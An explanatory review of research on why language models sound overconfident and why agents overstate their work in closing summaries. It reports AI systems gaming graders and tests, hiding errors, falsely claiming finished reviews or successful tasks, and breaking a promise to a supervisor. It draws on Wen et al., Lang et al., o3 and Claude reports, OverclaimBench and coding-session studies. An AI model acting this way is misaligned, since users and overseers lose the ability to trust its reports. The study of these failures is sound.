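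| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters approved of more outputs after training, but the models were rarely more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't distort it.

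Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. They didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The trained question-answering model was better than the untrained version at inventing evidence and at sticking to one side of an argument. In one example, both versions gave the same wrong answer to a question about academic publishing. The untrained version argued in general terms, while the trained version produced quotations full of statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. Both answers began with "I think", so the trained model did not persuade the rater by dropping that hedge.

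The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first check. A program computed the reward in this task, so the change came from its inadequate checks and can't have come from a human preference for confident language.

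Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the passage questions, the models' arguments weren't very convincing, so people often said they were unsure. This control makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning misleads people regardless of what it rewards.

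Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The training program cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive any of the passage. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

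They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

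Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive for models to mislead people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows it happening in ordinary training.

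Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters, who don't have time to check a long document for every answer. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. But their paper had presented the set-up as standard and hadn't mentioned either limit. Also, a rater with three minutes and a passage can check more than a reward model without one.

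The criticism affects how widely the result applies, but people still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. If neither the model nor the reward model can determine what is true, training can improve little except how convincing an answer is. In the repaired set-up, correct answers could get the model more reward, and it learned to give them more often. Real training probably includes questions of both kinds, and the risk is greatest on those that neither raters nor reward models can check.

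### Other explanations of overconfidence

Test scoring, as well as human ratings, may make a model sound too sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) blames tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. A model with only a 5% chance of naming Tanzania's capital correctly would therefore still score higher on average by guessing.

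If a wrong answer instead lost λ points, guessing would score p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with three points, when it is more than 75% sure.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, and reports that all use all-or-nothing grading with no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers compare models by their scores on these tests, so they have a reason to favour training methods that produce models that are good at guessing.

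This explanation predicts that models will stop saying "I don't know", but not that they will stop saying "I think", because a grader that checks only the answer gives "I think it's Dodoma" full marks. Rater bias predicts that models will drop "I think" as well. The two explanations are harder to tell apart when an LLM judge grades the answers, because some judges have marked correct answers wrong for containing a hedge.

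Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards, now common for mathematics and programming, creates the same incentive to guess during training itself. Models trained this way should therefore guess too much even if no human has ever rated their answers, and guess less if "I don't know" earns some reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rater bias doesn't explain this result, since the training used no human preferences about tone.

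A right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to hedged and plain versions of an answer, so under the formula above it leaves their relative shares unchanged. But it can still reduce hedging if hedged answers are wrong more often. Suppose a model hedges 40% of its answers to a question, and 32% of the hedged answers and 53% of the others are right. Those are the accuracy rates of hedged answers and answers with strengtheners in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If training eliminates all the wrong answers, the hedged share falls from 40% to about 29%, or (0.4 × 0.32) / (0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.53).

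If a model learns to answer a question correctly during training, it should hedge less on that question. Training does harm if the model also hedges less on new questions that it still gets wrong. Counting hedges before and after training therefore can't show whether raters are biased toward confident answers. To test for that bias, researchers would need to compare how raters score hedged and plain versions of answers that are equally likely to be right.

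A model could also copy a confident tone from the example answers used in fine-tuning. The people who write these answers usually know the facts or look them up, so they have little reason to write "I think". A model that imitates their tone on questions it can't answer will sound surer than it should. If this is the main cause of overconfidence, the problem should appear after fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, and adding honest expressions of doubt to the examples should reduce it.

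The evidence on whether confident example answers make models overconfident differs between wording and numerical scores. The GPT-3 version that had only been fine-tuned still used more hedges than strengtheners, which counts against confident examples as the source of confident wording. But Leng and colleagues' models already gave very overconfident numerical scores before PPO. Confident examples could explain this, but so could the original models, which Leng and colleagues didn't test. If a developer takes example answers from an assistant trained with RLHF, the new model could also pick up rater bias without any ratings of its own.

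These explanations can all be true. A model might learn a confident tone from examples, stop saying "I don't know" because of right-or-wrong rewards, and stop saying "I think" because of raters' preferences. To measure each effect, a developer would have to train copies of the same starting model, changing one part of the training at a time, and count abstentions and hedges separately.

### How newer models compare

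The wrong answers counted in *Wrong with Confidence* show that newer models still tend to answer without hedging but don't usually add strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023 when they asked questions without requesting any expression of confidence. The pattern also fits their preference data, in which plain statements beat both hedges and strengtheners.

Warning models that errors will be penalized has had only a limited effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested models that were told they would lose points for wrong answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the models did not abstain more often as the penalty grew, and between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong.

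Several models abstained more on GPQA, which has harder, graduate-level science questions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. GPT-4o declined to answer 21% of the questions at that penalty. Even the most accurate model was right only 74% of the time, so 21% is far too little. The test measured how models respond to instructions, and they might respond much more to the same penalty during training.

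Stated confidence varies a lot between models. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, the tuned Mistral model stated an average confidence of 92% on MMLU and was right 60% of the time. The tuned Qwen2.5 model was underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it stated 39% and was right 83% of the time, so training that made it more confident would have improved its calibration. The study's three models all date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how well calibrated today's best models are.

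## Why overstated closing summaries can earn higher ratings

A model working as an agent carries out a long task by reading files, running programs and editing text, and it usually finishes with a closing summary of what it did and found. The summary is an overclaim if it claims more than the model's record of its work supports. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review 40 files for security problems, and the agent opens only 28. If the agent then writes "I reviewed all 40 files and found no problems", that is an overclaim. An honest disclosure would be "I reviewed 28 of the 40 files and found no problems in those."

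Raters don't set out to reward overclaims, but they may do so anyway. The argument has four premises:

1. The rater sees the closing summary better than the work behind it.
2. A confident summary makes the rater less likely to check the work.
3. If the rater doesn't check, a claim to have finished scores higher than an admission of gaps.
4. Training makes whatever scores higher more common.

### How much of the work raters see

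Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a written description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls these descriptions the primary channel for explaining an agent's changes to human reviewers. Reviewers can also read the code, but that takes more time and skill. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that experienced developers prefer to inspect the code, while novices may rely on plain-language explanations.

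People who watch the agent work see much more. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers followed the agent's steps live for 84% of their prompts, and afterwards they preferred reading the changed code to reading the agent's explanation. For 23% of prompts, they were satisfied with what they had watched and checked nothing further. So the summary matters most after a long run that nobody watched. Paid raters are often in or near that position, as were the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who didn't have time to read the whole passage.

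### Whether a confident summary prevents a check

The most direct evidence comes from Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, in which participants with a confident advisor were less likely to pay for feedback. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players usually looked up answers that opened with a hedge. Both results concern short factual claims, which are much easier to check than a day's programming.

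In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning, or about each word, with darker red for greater doubt. Showing the model's doubt did not always prompt people to check its answers. People who saw the scores for each step did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, and people who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often.

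Participants may have treated the scores as a sign that the system had already done the checking for them. If so, a summary that admits a trivial gap could discourage a rater from looking for a serious one. But a diagram full of percentages is very different from "I think I covered everything", and the experiment didn't test expressions of certainty.

Tone is only one influence on whether people check an answer, and perhaps a small one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) finds that the decision to check depends mainly on the user, and that people who already trust chatbots are less likely to do it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. A rater judging somebody else's task usually has less at stake than the person who needs the result.

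### Whether claiming to have finished scores higher

Overstated summaries can earn higher ratings even when raters have no preference for confidence. A rater who believes that one agent reviewed 40 files and another reviewed 28 has a good reason to prefer the first. If the first agent overstated its count, the second gets a lower rating because it honestly disclosed how much it had reviewed.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people to rate an overstated summary and an honest one of the same unfinished run. The existing human evidence is less direct. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, refusals lowered a text's score more than any other error, and an admission of unfinished work resembles a partial refusal. But *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people were more satisfied with appropriately expressed uncertainty than with overconfidence,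 so some raters may score an honest disclosure higher than the argument assumes.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match, an experiment at OpenAI with an LLM judge. A model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. One letter opens "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly. (12)", which has 11 words. The model had noted in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact.

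The "(12)" is a small overclaim, and it worked because the judge didn't do its own count. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting when the model had broken the rule. The experiment supports the last two premises together, at least for a weak automated judge that OpenAI chose deliberately.

The general claim that training reinforces high-scoring behaviour has the best support of the four, because that is what the algorithms do. Training went wrong in a similar way in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where a model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. It is still uncertain how often an overclaim actually scores higher.

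### When overclaiming pays

Suppose raters score the file review from 1 to 5. They give the overclaim a 5 if they don't check it, and a 1 if they check and discover the 12 unopened files. The honest disclosure gets 3.5 either way. If q is the chance of a check, the overclaim's average score is:

5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 5 − 4q

Overclaiming therefore pays when 5 − 4q is greater than 3.5, which means when q is below 37.5%.

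Confident wording can push q below that line. Suppose raters checked 53% of hesitant summaries and 35% of confident ones, matching the shares of participants who bought feedback in Sah and colleagues' experiment. A hesitant overclaim would then average 2.88 and a confident one 3.60. Overclaiming would lower the model's average rating if the wording was hesitant and raise it if the wording was confident, so training would favour overclaiming and confident wording together. The percentages are only illustrative, because they count people who bought feedback at least once over five photographs.

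The threshold also depends on how raters score the honest disclosure. If they gave it 4.5, overclaiming would earn a higher average rating only when they checked less than 12.5% of the time. That threshold would rise to 62.5% if they disliked the admission enough to give it 2.5. Penalizing expressions of doubt therefore encourages overclaiming even when it doesn't affect how often raters check.

The calculation so far assumes that every check finds the gap. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters who could run the programs still accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones after the model was trained. If a check catches an overclaim only 52.1% of the time, raters have to check about 72% of summaries (0.375 / 0.521) before honest summaries earn higher average ratings.

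Checking may not be enough even then, because the reward model that scores new answers has to generalise from the raters' scores. Imagine that raters check everything and never miss a gap. In the data they label, 70% of the summaries that claim a complete review are true and earn 5, and the other 30% are false and earn 1. A reward model that can't tell the true ones from the false ones will learn their average:

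0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8

A new overclaim then earns 3.8 and an honest disclosure 3.5, even though no false claim has ever fooled a rater. The disclosure would score higher only if fewer than 62.5% of the claims in the data were true. Labels from early in training, when most claims of success are accurate, could therefore reward false claims later.

The model could also earn a 5 honestly by reviewing all 40 files, so the incentive to overclaim is strongest when the work is hard or the model's training discourages long runs. Barak and colleagues make a similar calculation for a programming problem. If a model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, it gets more reward on average by trying to fool the grader.

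### Ratings based on part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out a general version of the problem. The rater sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the run by its expected value under that belief. If G(s) is the true value of a run s, O(s) is the part the rater sees, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater then gives to each possible run s′, the run's apparent value is:

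G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same run always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF learns this apparent value, up to an additive constant. Training then optimises for the behaviour with the highest average apparent value. They apply the same reasoning to DPO.

The rater overestimates a run when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. The paper uses these errors to define two failures, both measured against the behaviour that is truly best:

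- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the agent's work more on average, and the work also looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the work less on average, but its true value is lower, because the agent has given up something useful to make a good impression.

The paper's central theorem is that if no behaviour both is best and looks best, then the best-looking behaviour must involve at least one of these failures.

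In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean it never tried to install a program, or it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, doing nothing 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5, which is worse because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Installation succeeds half the time, and successes always appear in the log. The average value is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 if the agent leaves errors visible, and 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 if it hides them.

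Now suppose the rater gives only a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure. An empty log then looks worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 to the rater, and hiding errors has an average apparent value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75. Training will teach the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these numbers, showing errors has the higher apparent value only if the rater is more than 80% sure that an empty log conceals a failure. In small simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the agent changed its behaviour at exactly the point their version of this calculation predicted.

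Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. If a successful installation normally prints no message and the rater assumes that no message means the agent skipped it, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

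Closing summaries fall slightly outside this theory, because Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the model itself tells the rater how things went, such as when a system that manages someone's savings falsely reports that they are growing. The mathematics still applies if the summary counts as part of the agent's output, like the log. But falsely writing "all tests pass" is easier than suppressing an error, which takes some knowledge of the system.

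The theory also assumes that raters don't know how the agent tends to behave. A rational rater who knew exactly how often it hid failures would discount an empty log by the right amount, and the apparent and true averages would be equal. Human raters could come closer to this with experience of a particular model, if they knew which model they were rating.

### Whether the ending carries extra weight

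A closing summary might also influence ratings because it comes last. Psychologists have found that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the peak-end rule.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that a better ending can lead people to choose a longer painful experience over a shorter one. Thirty-two students put one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for a minute. In another trial, they put the other hand in equally cold water for a minute, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain overall. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in patients' memories of colonoscopies. The worst pain and the pain near the end predicted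 how bad the procedure seemed afterwards, but its length did not.

By analogy with the peak-end rule, a rater reviewing a long, messy run might forgive the mess if the run ends with "Everything now works." But the original experiments concerned remembered pain, whereas a rater can reread the answer instead of relying on memory. The rule also gives weight to the most intense moment, so one alarming error in the middle could lower the rating despite a positive ending.

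Leng and colleagues' test is the closest to an experiment on closing lines, since reward models compared identical answers and preferred the one that ended with a high confidence score. However, the researchers didn't test human raters or try putting the score at the beginning. The idea that human raters give extra weight to an answer's last lines is therefore an inference. The main argument doesn't depend on it, because a rater who reads only the summary will be influenced by it wherever it appears.

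### False reports of success in o3 and Claude

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, a reasoning model released earlier that year, sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. The card explains that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders during reinforcement learning, even when their own reasoning shows doubt, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* likewise attributes lying about having finished tasks to the pursuit of reward in training.

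When training GPT-5, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, 47% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 17% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. When OpenAI deleted the images from questions about images, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5. These results are consistent with the argument that models overclaim less when admitting failure earns more reward, though GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways.

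Halstead and Westover suggest a more specific cause, though it remains a hypothesis. In one stage of training for OpenAI's o-series models, a reward model scored each answer without seeing the reasoning that led to it. It couldn't always detect when a model had lied about how it reached an answer, so it may have rewarded some lies. Lang and colleagues describe the same problem with human raters.

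Anthropic's models drew similar complaints. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often stopped early, said they had finished, and listed their achievements at length without making clear what was missing. Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility, but when asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

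Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a general drive to seem to have done well, made up of many learned habits rather than one deliberate plan. The suspected main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. This fits the threshold calculation, because the parts the models skipped tended to be difficult ones whose absence wasn't obvious. But the evidence is one person's experience, mostly of long unattended runs near the limit of what the models could do, and Greenblatt expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary supervised programming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) also found the pattern in models newer than those two.

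### Users who punish overselling

Many users hate being told that unfinished work is finished, so overclaiming ought to lower ratings. Gong and colleagues studied 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found 406 whose descriptions badly mismatched the code. The most common fault was claiming changes the agent hadn't made. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched requests they accepted took 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others.

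Training agents on these decisions might not reward overclaiming. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description, since an agent that misdescribes its code may also have written worse code. Reviewers might have rejected the same code even more often with an honest description.

Raters can also penalize an overstated summary only if they discover the problem before they rate it. A user who approves a file review and learns three weeks later that some files were never opened will be angry, but the approval may already be in the training data. Dissatisfied customers still give developers a reason to fix the problem, and Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year. Greenblatt was much more pessimistic about work that even experts find hard to judge, where users may never discover that a summary was overstated.

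### Reflex or pursuit of reward

Some critics of Greenblatt's interpretation think that the models picked up reflexes in training and aren't seeking anyone's approval. An agent that wanted to please its user would stop overselling once the user complained, but models often keep doing it after being explicitly told not to. In an example from Greenblatt's own account, a script prevented the agent from stopping until it confirmed that it had gone through a checklist, and the agent sometimes did so falsely.

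The four premises are compatible with a model overstating its summaries either by reflex or in pursuit of reward, because training can reinforce a reflex as easily as a goal. A reflex would persist with users who dislike it, while a model that pursued reward would become honest wherever it expected honesty to be rewarded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence of the second kind of behaviour in versions of o3 saved during training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it then turned out to need to finish the task.

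The two copies of an early version behaved similarly. A late version's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, and a fixed reflex wouldn't respond to that belief. However, these versions had received no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently, and breaking a promise isn't the same as overstating a summary. Reflexes could still explain much of what Greenblatt saw.

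### Automated graders

The most serious problem with blaming human raters is that the reward may not have come from people. In its account of o3, OpenAI blames "fallible graders" without specifying whether they were people, reward models or programs. In Barak and colleagues' word-count experiment, the grader was a language model. Greenblatt also found that AI reviewers were often misled by write-ups, and that runs that cheated could look better to them while achieving less.

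Like a human rater, an automated grader can reward overclaims because it reads the summary without checking the work. Human dislike of hedging then plays no part, unless the grader learned it from preference data. Greenblatt observed that overselling is worst on hard-to-check tasks, but this doesn't show which kind of grader is responsible, because neither can reliably check the work on those tasks. A developer could find out by training some copies of a model with human ratings and others with automated grades, all on the same unfinished tasks, and comparing each copy's closing summaries with the record of what it did.

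## How often models overstate what they did or found

In 2026, several teams measured how often AI agents overstated their work in reports, and their figures range from under 2% to over 80%. Much of the spread arises because the teams counted different things and divided by different totals. None of the figures shows that human raters caused the behaviour, because every team studied finished models without varying their training.

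### Overclaims, omissions and admissions

Smyth and colleagues classify summaries of incomplete work as overclaims, admissions or omissions. If an agent has to review 40 files but opens only 28, saying it reviewed them all is an overclaim, and giving the true count is an admission. Writing only "I found no problems" is an omission, because it doesn't mention that 12 files were left unopened. Smyth and colleagues count both overclaims and omissions as misleading, since both leave the reader unaware of the unopened files.

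Sorting summaries this way requires only the summary and a log of what the agent opened, so nobody has to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone or just lost count. The sorting also doesn't depend on how well the agent did the work. An agent could find every security hole in the 28 files and still overstate how many it read.

Overclaiming differs from hallucination, which usually means stating something false about the world or a text. If an agent reports a password in a file that contains none, someone has to open the file to catch the mistake. If it claims to have read a file it never opened, the log of its actions shows that the claim is false, and the agent already has access to that log. Better knowledge of the world could reduce hallucinations, but an agent needs no extra knowledge to avoid claiming actions it didn't take.

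Overclaiming also differs from sycophancy, which means agreeing with a view the user has expressed. A user who writes "This code looks safe, doesn't it?" invites sycophancy, but a model can also overclaim when a user asks it to review 40 files and expresses no opinion about them.

### Unread files in OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench from five review tasks. Agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review a cloud configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Each set of files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything, and asked them to report how they had scoped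 the review.

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs.

The test of whether agents had read the files was lenient. A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool output, which could happen when the agent had only searched for a word. Reading by subagents, helpers that an agent can assign part of a job, also counted. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Requiring every unique line to appear would have raised that figure to 80.7%.

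An LLM judge then compared the summaries of the 774 incomplete runs with the lists of files read. It classified 409 summaries as overclaims, 213 as omissions and 152 as admissions. Counting overclaims and omissions as misleading, 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs had misleading summaries.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Overclaims | Omissions | Admissions | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
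|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
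| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

Each row covers 100 runs, or 40 for Gemini. Grok-4.6's results show why omissions should be counted. It made the fewest false claims of any model, but it usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted that it hadn't read some files or falsely claimed that it had. A test that counted only explicit false claims would rate Grok far better than Opus, because Grok made them in 10% of incomplete runs and Opus in 59%, although Opus misled its reader less often.

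More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones. OpenAI had begun rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks before it released the GPT-5.6 models, yet 93.6% of those models' incomplete runs were still misleading. The reviews in OverclaimBench were long but possible, so that training may not have carried over to tasks the models could have finished.

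Each task also contained one to four planted defects, which show whether the unread files mattered. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. They missed 32.4% of the defects in runs where they covered every file, 58.2% in runs where they falsely claimed to have done so, and 42.0% in omission runs.

Runs that admitted the gap had the highest miss rate, at 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Readers of these reviews at least knew not to rely on the results. But a rater who scored reviews by the number of defects found would have given these runs the lowest marks, even if the rater valued candour.

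In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Requiring them produced more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, that share rose. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, which may be part of the explanation.

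These figures come from demanding reviews and don't give a rate for agent work in general. The researchers developed only five tasks, mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They used large, tangled collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But some agents may have recognised that they were being tested and behaved better than usual.

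Smyth and colleagues did not test causes, but one explanation they offer does not require raters to have been fooled. If every training task was easy enough that models did the work they reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model that had learned only to say "I reviewed every file", whether or not it had, would have looked perfect until the reviews got long.

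### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 work reports with the record of the work. They drew the reports, one per session, from *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 real sessions between coding agents and open-source developers, with more than 63,000 user prompts. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), counting a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported.

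That is a low threshold, because one wrong detail in a long report is enough. For example, one agent said a list had "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. But 57 of the reports contained three or more unfaithful claims.

The unfaithful claims were also concentrated in a minority of reports. The error rates that Yang and colleagues give for their automated detector imply that about a fifth of the claims it checked were unfaithful. With roughly six claims to a report, about 73% of reports would have contained at least one unfaithful claim if these were distributed at random. The actual share was about half that.

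Yang and colleagues don't offer 37% as an estimate for *SWE-chat* as a whole. Some claims could not be confirmed or refuted from the record, and a developer who gave up on a session may have left no log. The collection also excludes private company code.

To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they turned to a different set of sessions, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. This gave 339 claims:

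| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after sending the changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 to-do items reported when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A part of the program blamed for a fault without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version called "healthy" because of a check on the old one |

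Some claims fit more than one type, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

The agents had usually done real work. In the "Done" example, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result, but to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's copy, where it had to go to update the pull request. A rater who saw 225 passing tests would have good reason to believe the report. In other cases the code worked only under some of the promised conditions. One agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the page still requested only 100.

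The 69.3% may be too high for false claims in general, because the cases include only those a user noticed. Users find out that a claim that something works is false as soon as they try it, but they may never find out that an explanation of a fault is wrong.

About 40% of users' messages in the challenged cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Sorting out the problem took three more user messages in the median case and nine or more in the worst tenth of cases.

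Another analysis of 8,600 sessions, from *SWE-chat* and one research group's own use of agents, found severe overselling in only 1.8%. The group counted overselling as severe if it was blatant, such as made-up results, or consequential, such as untested code going live under a false assurance. An LLM judge applied this definition, with instructions to treat unclear cases as not severe, and a second model argued against each severe verdict.

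In one severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen blank replies to questions meant for the user. The agent invented an answer to each and saved them as the user's decisions. In another case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" even though it had no way of seeing the page. The group didn't count this as severe because the user could check the link at a glance.

The 37% and 1.8% figures are compatible. Yang and colleagues took one report from each session, so at least 37% of their sessions contained an unfaithful claim of some size. If 1.8% of the same sessions had contained a severe one, that would be about one in twenty of the sessions with any unfaithful claim. The ratio is rough because the two teams used different samples and judges, but it is consistent with small overstatements being common and severe ones rare.

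Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which 22.58% of misbehaviour episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting. This is not the share of all sessions or reports.

### Claims of success after a failed task

Customer service offers a cleaner test, because a program can check whether the customer got what the agent promised. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer requests such as flight changes and refunds. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures, the agent's final message still claimed success, which Advani calls "false success". A typical message might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database contains no such refund.

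The 616 cases are 35.6% of the failures but only 6.2% of all runs. The first figure measures how often agents misreport a failure, and the second how often a customer is wrongly told that a request succeeded. Models differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, often after reasoning about why the request should have worked.

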